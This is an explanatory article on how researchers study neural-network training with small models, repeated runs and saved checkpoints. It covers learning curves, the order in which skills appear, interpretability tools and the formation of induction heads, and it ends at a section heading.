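# Studying how neural networks learn with small models and repeated training runs

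## Why training is studied with small models

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic procedure that sets them. Research on training dynamics studies how a network's abilities and inner workings change during training, and how the outcome would differ with other data or settings. Most of this research uses small models because it requires many complete training runs, and nobody can afford to train a large model that often. Some researchers want to explain how a mechanism inside the network forms. Others plan to build a large model and want to settle its design beforehand on smaller, cheaper ones.

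### What happens in a training run

Most of these networks are language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that". The model computes these probabilities using numbers called parameters, most of which are weights that the network multiplies its inputs by. The smallest research models have a few million parameters, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion.

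Training starts from random weights. The model receives a passage of ordinary text and, at each position, predicts the next token from the ones before it. The loss is the error of those predictions. For a passage of $T$ tokens, the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* defines it as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

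The model above has a loss of about 0.82 on the next token if the true word is "all", and about 2.53 if it is "that". The loss would be zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1.

An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter, which shows how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. Every parameter moves a short distance against its slope:

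$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the parameters at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales each update. Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. In practice engineers use refinements of this rule, such as the Adam optimiser, which follow the same principle. A training run consists of a very large number of these steps.

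Each step uses a fresh batch of text. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters for other researchers to examine. Every model processed a batch of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per step and ran for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The peak learning rate was 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.00012 for the largest. Learning rate and batch size are hyperparameters, meaning that people choose them before the run starts and the gradient does not change them. They also interact, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that under the plain rule above, doubling both and halving the number of steps often leaves the path of training almost unchanged.

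Part of the result of a training run is due to chance. A random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training text, so the same recipe gives a different run when the seed changes. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *PolyPythias* that a conclusion from a single run may mislead.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all the language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total at each position in the text is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into probabilities for the next token.

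Information moves between positions only through attention heads. Jurafsky and Martin, in the textbook's 2025 chapter on transformers, illustrate the need for them with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired": to represent "it" properly, the model has to bring in information from "chicken". A head does this by matching. From the vector at the current position $i$ it computes a query $q_i$, and from each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, all through learned matrices. The match between query and key determines how much of each value the head passes on:

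$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A feedforward layer follows the attention heads and processes each position separately. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model has 48 heads (6 layers of 8), which a researcher can examine one by one, while the 12-billion-parameter model has 1,440.

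The terms "circuit" and "induction head" come from interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute. In 2020 a team at OpenAI under Chris Olah proposed that features, the basic units of a network's representations, correspond to directions in vector space, and that weights connect features into circuits. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* describes these claims as speculative. Researchers now use "circuit" a little more loosely, for any set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The induction head, the component that comes up most often, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict the token that followed it. In a text that has already mentioned "Mrs Okafor", it makes "Okafor" more likely after a second "Mrs".

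### Three comparisons

An experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value of a run. Few sciences can observe what they study this closely, and Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to understanding is complexity rather than a lack of access. Because a full record of a billion numbers explains nothing by itself, researchers make comparisons. They compare one step of a run with another, using saved copies of the weights called checkpoints. They also compare a run with a repeat that has a new seed or one changed ingredient, and one model size with another.

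*How a model got its weights* describes work by Trott and a colleague on Pythia models and ambiguous words such as "lamb", which has different meanings in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". At each checkpoint, they measured how well the similarity between the model's vectors for a word in different contexts matched human judgements of relatedness. The match began to rise sharply at around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. At the same time, two of the four attention heads in the third layer of a 14-million-parameter model started to give weight to the disambiguating word. Timing alone cannot show that the heads caused the improvement, so the researchers disabled them at each checkpoint. This reduced performance late in training but not early on, when the model could not yet do the task.

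Larger models kept improving after the small ones had levelled off, and disabling any single head did less damage because other heads did overlapping work. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the layers containing the responsible heads also varied from one seed to the next. The finding that some head learns to disambiguate nouns at about step 1,000 is therefore more likely to hold for transformers in general than the finding that the second head of layer three does so, which is specific to one run.

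The two uses of small models require different similarities to larger models. When someone studies a small model to explain a mechanism, the explanation is of wider interest only if larger models contain the same mechanism or something recognisably like it. When someone is choosing a training recipe, the small model serves as a proxy model, a stand-in for the larger target model. The options only have to rank in the same order on the proxy as on the target. This might happen even if the proxy shares none of the target's inner workings, and a mechanism that recurs at every size might still be no help in deciding which data to use.

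### What a run costs

The usual estimate of the computation in a training run is $c = 6pd$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $d$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and four more to compute the gradient. This formula gives about $1.8\times10^{21}$ operations for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on over 15 trillion tokens, it gives about $3.6\times10^{25}$, about 20,000 times as many.

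Larger models also need more data to make good use of their size. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) used scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to model size, data and compute, to recommend that parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion. If the number of tokens is $d = kp$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $k$ is a constant, then training compute is $c = 6kp^2$, so doubling the model's size quadruples the compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a series of models that double in size at each step. A model with 1 billion parameters is 8 times as large as one with 134 million, so training it once takes as much compute as 64 runs of the smaller model. The same compute would cover 1,024 runs of a model with 34 million parameters, which is 32 times smaller, or 65,536 runs of one with 4 million, which is 256 times smaller.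 The 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

The same team used this to revisit where in a transformer to put the layers that keep its internal values in range, a design question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They trained 1,535 models with 4M, 34M and 134M parameters. By the ratio above, the whole experiment used about as much compute as training a billion-parameter model four or five times, and the 256 runs at 134M account for nearly all of that.

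Training compute grows with the square of model size only when the data grows in proportion to the model. Pythia's designers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. This makes the models comparable step by step, but compute then rises only in proportion to size, and the small models use more of it than they need to. When van der Wal and colleagues repeated Pythia training with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, they stopped at 410 million parameters, using their limited compute for more seeds and checkpoints instead of larger models. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones, so finding good settings takes a longer search, which uses up part of the compute saved by training small models.

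*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The shares for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%, with wide margins of error. The remainder includes spending on synthetic data and on models that are never released, but a good part of it goes on finding out what works before the final run. Better small-scale methods could reduce that part.

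### The case for a science of training

Small models save money on experiments, but that is not obviously a reason to seek explanations from them. The position paper by Biderman and colleagues makes the fullest argument for doing so. They borrow the film-making phrase "fix it in post" to describe the habit of letting problems arise in training and then patching the finished model. These patches tend to be superficial. Further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and users have bypassed it by asking questions in the past tense or in a language with little text online. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the outputs more varied but did not remove the bias from the model.

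Ignoring training can also mislead interpretability researchers. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the position paper, had told Quanta Magazine (2025) that without knowing a model's origins, "you don't understand why anything works". For example, Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that neurons that respond to a single class of output, which once seemed a promising way to interpret a network, harm its performance. Ranadive and colleagues later explained that this is because the neurons are left over from early training, which nobody could have learned from the finished network alone.

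Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before. The first is predicting a property of a model from its training setup, ideally before the run begins. The second is intervening, or noticing during a run that it is heading for a bad result and redirecting it. The third is designing training, which means choosing the desired properties in advance and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them. Prediction already works reasonably well for loss, but design has hardly started. For example, a developer might want an image model to show women in each profession at the rate found in official employment statistics. Setting the share of women in the training images to that rate does not achieve this, and according to the paper no known training method does.

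The paper treats these abilities as signs of understanding, not as understanding itself. A curve fitted to past runs may predict well without explaining anything, and a long enough search may find a recipe that works for reasons nobody can explain. Either result could be enough for an engineer, but not for someone using small models to understand how training works.

Many engineers would say that experiments, benchmarks and patches are enough as long as systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues accept that this approach has succeeded but argue that the success is fragile, because without predictive theories, failures come as a surprise and what worked at one scale is a poor guide to the next. The claim about scale looks weaker after Lourie and colleagues got useful guidance from small models, mainly by tuning them far more thoroughly than is customary. However, their method covers changes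 to the model with the training data held fixed. A bias like DALL-E 2's may well originate in the data, so their result hardly settles the concern about scale for the behaviours that matter most to Biderman and colleagues.

Some safety researchers make a related argument that companies are deploying models now and cannot wait for theory. The position paper accepts this and argues only that researchers should develop theory as well.

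A newer view is that AI systems can do the research themselves, and that people need not understand the insights if the automated process reliably produces better models. The paper replies that this confuses optimisation with understanding and turns the research process into another black box. That objection is fair for a system that only searches for better scores, but weaker for one that correctly predicts the results of runs nobody has yet made, which would meet the paper's own first test. Either kind of system would need a great many training runs that each take little compute.

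Biderman and colleagues answer the remaining objection, that neural networks are too complex, or training too random, for a useful theory. They argue that partial and approximate theories already predict some things, and that thermodynamics and genetics explained processes at least as disorderly in statistical terms. Simon and colleagues are more confident, and expect a mathematical theory of average behaviour comparable to the mechanics of physics. But they expect it to fail in many small-scale or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. If they are right, a law that fails in a 4M model may still hold in the models people use, which is the reverse of the usual worry that a finding from a small model will not hold in a large one.

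## Comparing checkpoints from one training run

A checkpoint study runs the same test on many saved copies of one model and plots the score against the training step. The curve shows when an ability appeared, how quickly it came, and whether it later faded. Testing takes little compute compared with training. Many researchers download checkpoints released by others, so they can only test the model at the steps its developers chose to save.

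### Which steps to save

Researchers don't save every training step because a single copy of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model takes about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model: the random weights at step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to 512, and after that every thousandth step. They also released tools that reconstruct the training text batch by batch, so researchers can look up the text a model had been trained on by any given checkpoint.

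The early checkpoints are spaced at doubling intervals because a model changes fastest at the start of training. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) examined the text its models generated at different steps. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, the models repeated stock phrases, and 86.5% of the outputs contained "of the first". By step 10,000, the models generally completed a sentence coherently, and the remaining 990,000 steps mainly made the text more specific and less repetitive. Step counts are not comparable between projects because batch sizes differ. These runs used small batches, so their first 1,000 steps covered only 33 million tokens, which a Pythia model processes in 16 steps. If Pythia had saved checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, they would probably have missed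 the whole progression to coherent sentences.

Chang and colleagues chose a smoother schedule than Pythia's, in which the interval between checkpoints grows in proportion to the steps already taken. If the interval is $s_0$ at the start and $s_1$ at the final step $t_1$, the $n$th checkpoint falls at

$$\text{step}(n)=\frac{s_0t_1}{s_1-s_0}\left(e^{\,n(s_1-s_0)/t_1}-1\right)$$

The interval between checkpoints grows from 100 to 25,000 steps over a run of a million steps. The checkpoints fall at steps 0, 101, 205 and so on up to 981,536, for a total of 222.

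A researcher can date an event only to the interval between two saved checkpoints, so two events in the same interval look simultaneous. If a measurement rises and falls back within an interval, the researcher will miss the change. For example, *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the matrix that turns a model's last internal state into token scores reorganises most between steps 512 and about 1,600. Pythia has only one checkpoint inside that period, at step 1,000.

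OLMo 3, a more recent open model from the research institute Ai2, has a larger gap in its early checkpoints. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied when models learn word forms such as plurals and tenses. Pythia begins to improve on these forms at or before about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 48. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model appears to follow the same course, but Ai2 released no checkpoints early enough to show when the improvement begins.

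OLMo 3 was also trained in three stages, which Shirin Abkenar and colleagues label language acquisition, reasoning acquisition and long-context extension, so its checkpoints do not form one uniform series like Pythia's. When a score changes between the end of one stage and the start of the next, the new kind of training text may have caused the change, rather than the additional training.

### Which tests to run

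A test for comparing checkpoints has to work on early ones, which cannot follow instructions. Researchers therefore supply the possible answers and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them, rather than asking it to write an answer. To test plurals, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues gave models the words "I love" and compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." as the next words. The full stop matters because without it "book" could be the beginning of "book clubs". By the end of training, both Pythia and OLMo 3 made the correct forms roughly 30 to 35 times as probable as the wrong ones.

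The same team concluded that models learn word forms before meanings, because the internal vectors for words settled much later, after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia. This comparison is less reliable than the curves themselves, because the team measured settling as a vector's similarity to its final checkpoint version. That similarity must reach its maximum at the end of the run, whatever the vector represents.

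Some tests need only the weights, or the weights and a little text. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) measured the size of the weights in each checkpoint of an earlier Ai2 model, OLMo 7B 0724. He also ran 500 documents through each checkpoint and recorded the activations, the values the network computes as it processes text. Typical weights and activations shrank during training, while a few outliers grew. An earlier study of another model, T5, had found that the weights grew overall, so even this simple measurement can give opposite results in different runs. The result mattered to Ai2 because small activations and large outliers may both have contributed to instability in the OLMo run.

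The arithmetic used to run checkpoints can also distort a curve. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran every checkpoint in 32-bit arithmetic because of a known problem with the 16-bit arithmetic used in Pythia's training.

### Learning curves for single tokens

The average loss of a run usually falls smoothly, which hides much of what changes, so Chang and colleagues followed individual tokens. They trained a model with 124 million parameters five times on the same 5.1 billion tokens of English web text, with a new seed and data order each time. They then picked ten tokens from each of 100,000 passages that the models had not seen and measured each token's surprisal at every checkpoint, which gave a million learning curves per run. Surprisal is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the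 model gives the token based on the words before it. This is the loss on one token in base-two logarithms.

They compared the models with n-gram models to describe the overall course of training. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the previous $n-1$ tokens by counting sequences in the training text. A 1-gram model ignores the context and uses only how common each token is. The network's surprisals matched the 1-gram model best at around step 1,000, then came closest to the 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models in that order. The network behaves at first as if it had counted only single tokens, and later as if it had counted longer and longer sequences, though it need not do any counting internally. Michaelov and colleagues found the same progression in Pythia and other model families.

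The surprisal of a single token changes much less smoothly during training than the average does. It often drops suddenly, and sometimes it rises again for a long stretch, which Chang and colleagues call forgetting. They examined 269 tokens that the models had forgotten badly during training but predicted very well at the end. In 92% of these cases, surprisal had jumped by more than 2.5 bits and then fallen back.

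These jumps are surprisingly repeatable. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. The text came in a different order in each run, so the jumps cannot be due to a particular passage the model had just read. Chang and colleagues infer that some learning becomes possible only after earlier learning has brought the model to a certain state. All five runs used the same learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rose for 10,000 steps and then declined steadily. That could explain some changes around step 10,000, but a steady decline is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in one token's curve much later.

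A token's frequency accounted for 76% of the variation in when the models learned it, but only 8% of the variation in how much they forgot it. Forgetting depended more on whether the token was likely to follow the four before it. This is somewhat useful to developers, because a model whose average loss has levelled off may still be changing its predictions for rare medical or legal terms.

The definition of when a token is learned can produce misleading dates. Chang and colleagues smoothed each token's surprisal curve and took the first point at which surprisal was halfway between random guessing and the lowest value the token ever reached. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives about 15.6 bits, so a token whose lowest surprisal is 3.6 bits counts as learned when it reaches 9.6. But if a token's lowest surprisal is 15 bits, its halfway point is 15.3, which it may pass by chance in the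 first few hundred steps. Among 122 improbable tokens with very early dates, 96% never improved on random guessing by more than 5%, so their early dates don't show that the models learned them.

### The order in which skills appear

The same problem arises when researchers try to work out when a model acquires a whole skill. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models acquire skills in the same order, which they call an implicit curriculum. They assembled 91 tasks with short, unambiguous answers. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French or naming the capital of Afghanistan. The other 38 were composite and mostly chained simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

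The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Besides Pythia, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the study included two LLM360 models, one trained largely on ordinary text and the other on much more program code. The team tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, all from within the first trillion tokens of training. A task counted as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison. The models learned copying and simple pronoun resolution first, then changing letter case, then word forms, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks.

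Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of task $i$ in two models, and there are $n$ tasks without ties, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. In the invented five-task example below, the weak model never learns arithmetic.

| Task | Strong model | Weak model, fixed threshold | Weak model, relative threshold |
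|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Upper case | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Plurals | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Translation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a fixed threshold, the two models learn the tasks in the same order, except that upper case and plurals are swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. With a relative threshold, a task counts as learned when a model reaches, say, half of its own best score on it. If the weak model's best score in arithmetic is 4%, it needs only 2%, which it may get by lucky guesses at the first checkpoint. If so, arithmetic moves from last place to first in that model's order, and every other task moves down one place. The squared differences then add up to 22, and $\rho$ falls to −0.1.

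Liu and colleagues found this pattern. With the fixed threshold, the mean correlation over 45 pairs of models was .81, ranging from .64 for Pythia-410M and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to .93 for pairs of OLMo models. With relative thresholds, the mean was about .5, and the correlation between one Pythia model and the largest OLMo 2 was below .1. They suggest that a fixed threshold marks the point at which a model can carry out the computation, and that a relative threshold may not.

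That is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold, but timing alone does not account for the .81. The study put all tasks that a model never acquired into one group at the end of that model's order, so two models also agree whenever they both fail at the same task. Tasks that differ widely in difficulty would also produce some agreement, even if no skill depended on another. The longest runs have gaps of tens of billions of tokens between checkpoints, so the study cannot determine the order of skills that appear in the first few thousand steps.

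The evidence that models learn composite skills after their components is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the composite task no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the simple tasks, and in three cases before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a text, which suggests that this task was harder for the models than its designers expected.

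The study also used the models' internals to predict learning curves. For each task, Liu and colleagues averaged the internal state just before the answer over the prompts that the model got right. They then left out one composite task $c$ and predicted its accuracy at each step $t$ from the accuracies $y_t$ of the other tasks, giving more influence to tasks with similar internal states:

$$\hat a_c(t)=k_c^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t$$

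Here $k_c$ holds the similarities between the left-out task and the others, $K$ holds those among the others, and $\lambda$ keeps the fit from becoming too sensitive. Over 26 composite tasks, the mean $R^2$ ranged from .68 to .84 depending on the model. This $R^2$ is a squared correlation, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. The average error in predicted accuracy ranged from 7 to nearly 20 percentage points. Predicting from simple tasks alone raised the error by 13.5 points on average, so much of the success came from other composite tasks that resemble the left-out one.

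The method needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, so it can reconstruct how a model learned a skill but cannot forecast a skill that has yet to appear. The stable order in which skills appear may be more useful in practice, because engineers could test a large model on the tasks during training and see whether its skills are appearing on schedule.

### When the output lags behind the internals

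All of these curves show when learning appears in the model's output. The last step in producing that output is multiplying by the unembedding matrix, or readout, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The readout starts out random, like the model's other weights, so a model may represent the information needed for a task before its readout can turn that information into correct output.

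He and colleagues tested this on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are", not "is". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate singular from plural subjects along a direction in the model's internal state. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probe was nearly perfect by step 512, when the model's choice between the two verbs was still no better than chance. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens alone or on random numbers stayed near chance, so the information was probably in the model and not supplied by the probe.

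The team also fed the internal state of one checkpoint into the readout of another. At step 1,000, the one-billion-parameter model chose the right verb in 80% of cases with its own readout and in 92.5% with the final checkpoint's readout. This is weaker evidence than the probe, because the advantage disappeared when the team rotated the final readout to line up with the early one.

The lag also affects comparisons of training recipes on unfinished runs. He et al. trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. After 0.27 billion tokens, the run with four times the normal readout learning rate had a loss 1.20 lower than the baseline. By the end, at 10 billion tokens, all the runs were within 0.06 of each other. An engineer who stopped early would have greatly overestimated the difference between the settings. They ran each setting only once. The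 effect may well be smaller in larger models, because the readout holds about 42% of the parameters in such a small model, compared with about 10% in the one-billion-parameter Pythia.

### Following a feature through training

A probe finds only what the researcher already has labels for. To discover features without labels, interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector $x$ from a few of them. Its training minimises

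$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt vector and $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which feature $i$ is active. The first term demands accuracy and the second keeps most features switched off, which often leaves each one with a recognisable meaning.

Features are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 300 in a dictionary trained on the step 1,000 checkpoint has no connection with feature 300 in one trained on the step 2,000 checkpoint. Matching features by similarity is unreliable, because even two dictionaries trained on the same activations with different seeds learn partly different features. The model's own directions also change between checkpoints, so a feature could keep its meaning and still not resemble its earlier version.

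In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) start each autoencoder from the finished autoencoder of the previous checkpoint. Activations change little from one checkpoint to the next, so each feature usually needs only a small adjustment and keeps its number. The later autoencoders also need less than a twentieth of the usual training. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, features for a single token, such as "century", existed from the start. Even a network with random weights passes on the identity of each token, so such features can exist before training. Features for concepts, such as one that responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()", formed gradually.

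To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 places in a text where a feature was most active in the final model. At each earlier checkpoint, they computed how similar the activations at those places were to one another, compared with activations at random places. For most features, the similarity rose smoothly. The features' directions kept shifting even after their meanings had settled. Because the measurement starts from the final model, it cannot detect a feature that formed early and then vanished.

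A crosscoder avoids that restriction by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints at once. He and colleagues describe the version that Ge, Shu and colleagues developed in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026). For the same token in the same text, the crosscoder combines the activations $x^{(t)}$ from every checkpoint $t$ into one shared code $z$, and then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that code:

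$$z=\sum_t\left(x^{(t)}E^{(t)}+b_E^{(t)}\right),\qquad \hat x^{(t)}=a^{(t)}D^{(t)}+b_D^{(t)}$$

The matrices $E^{(t)}$ and $D^{(t)}$ map into and out of the code, and the $b$ terms are constants. Each feature $f$ has one entry $z_f$ in the code but a separate direction $D_f^{(t)}$ at every checkpoint. The feature is active at checkpoint $t$ only if $z_f\|D_f^{(t)}\|$ exceeds a learned threshold; otherwise $a_f^{(t)}$ is zero. A feature can therefore appear or fade as the length of its direction changes, while its index $f$ stays the same. However, this method assumes that features at different checkpoints are the same if they respond to the same text, even if the model computes them differently.

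Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three Pythia checkpoints at a time. They found features that changed from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. These changes continued after task accuracy had stopped rising. Reconstruction was somewhat worse when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

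The results still depend heavily on which checkpoints are included. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the readout weights of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model at 32 checkpoints and classified 24% of its features as peaking early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

### Neurons left over from early training

Most studies of circuits look at a single model and often at a single checkpoint, as Biderman and colleagues note in their position paper. The neurons left over from early training, which respond mainly to one class of image, show how misleading that can be. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied them in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which they trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They scored each neuron by

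$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for its favourite class, $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the others, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5.

In the finished network, disabling the selective neurons in the early and middle layers did less damage than disabling random ones. Average selectivity in these layers had risen sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and fallen over the next three to five. When Ranadive and colleagues disabled the selective neurons at successive checkpoints, the damage was greatest in the early epochs, although this was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. Disabling random neurons still did more damage at every checkpoint, so the network's decisions never depended mainly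 on the selective ones.

Ranadive and colleagues also retrained the network with a penalty on selectivity. Applying the penalty from the first epoch made the final network significantly less accurate, but starting it at epoch 5 left the final accuracy about the same as without it. They suspect that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut while the network is still close to linear, but they do not know how this helps later learning. Networks are sensitive to many kinds of disturbance early in training, including wrongly labelled data, so part of the harm may come from the penalty itself rather than the lack of selective neurons.

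## Detecting abrupt changes during training

A network goes through a phase transition when its behaviour or internal structure changes qualitatively over a short stretch of training. The term comes from physics, where ice melts at a definite temperature, but the analogy is loose because training moves in small steps and nothing in a network changes instantaneously. Researchers differ in what they count as a phase transition. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) look for a bend in the loss curve after which the model does not fall back to chance performance. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term for any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, and do not assume that both shift at once.

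Abrupt changes in a model's performance often come from gradual changes inside it. In grokking, a small network suddenly begins to answer new questions correctly long after memorising its training examples, but the mechanism behind the correct answers grows gradually before test accuracy jumps. Barez and colleagues also describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly took on similar behaviour, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the model's output. A sudden jump in a score therefore does not prove that any single component appeared suddenly, and a researcher who finds only gradual change inside the model has not necessarily overlooked something.

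### The formation of induction heads

The best-known phase transition in language models occurs early in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) found it by examining 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters, at successive checkpoints.

An induction head continues a pattern of the form A B ... A with B, whatever tokens A and B are. In the simplest case, this takes two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of B also records that A came before it. When A appears again, the second head, which is the induction head itself, attends to a position that records a preceding A and predicts the token there, B. A standard one-layer model cannot do this because the second head's keys must include the output of an earlier head.

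To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave the models sequences of random tokens and then repeated them. A head qualified if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and made that token more likely to be predicted next. Because the tokens were random, a head could not qualify by relying on memorised common phrases.

They also measured in-context learning, by which they meant how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than early in it. Their score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many passages:

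$$\text{score}=L_{500}-L_{50}$$

A score of −0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) means that the typical probability of the correct token is $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$ times as high at the later position. In models with more than one layer, this gain was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there until the end of the run. The final gain was about the same in small and large models. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a small bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

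The change looks less sudden on a logarithmic scale. For the large models, the window was perhaps 1–2% of the run, but the number of tokens processed doubled within it. A Pythia model would reach the same token counts between about steps 1,200 and 2,400, where only one public checkpoint exists.

Individual predictions changed in the way an induction head would change them. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

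Still, two things that happen together may have a common cause. The models might have learned at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. Olsson and colleagues ruled out a scheduled change in the learning rate, and then altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ mixes the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before:

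$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

The number $\alpha^h$ is learned during training, and $\sigma$ converts it to a proportion between 0 and 1. The position of B now carries information about A without an earlier layer, so a single head can perform induction. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner, and both happened. The change would also help any other mechanism that depends on the preceding token, so the results do not fully isolate the effect of induction heads.

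The strongest evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning came from removing heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. In small models that also had feedforward layers, induction heads contributed to in-context learning, but it is less certain that they account for most of it, because attention and feedforward layers can produce it jointly. Heads were not removed from the full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational, and it comes from one run per model with as few as 15 checkpoints.

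The constant score after the transition is also weaker evidence than it seems that the mechanism stays the same. Predictions at the 50th token, which serve as the score's baseline, keep improving throughout training, and the model may need new mechanisms to maintain the same gap over them.

### How a smooth average hides sudden gains

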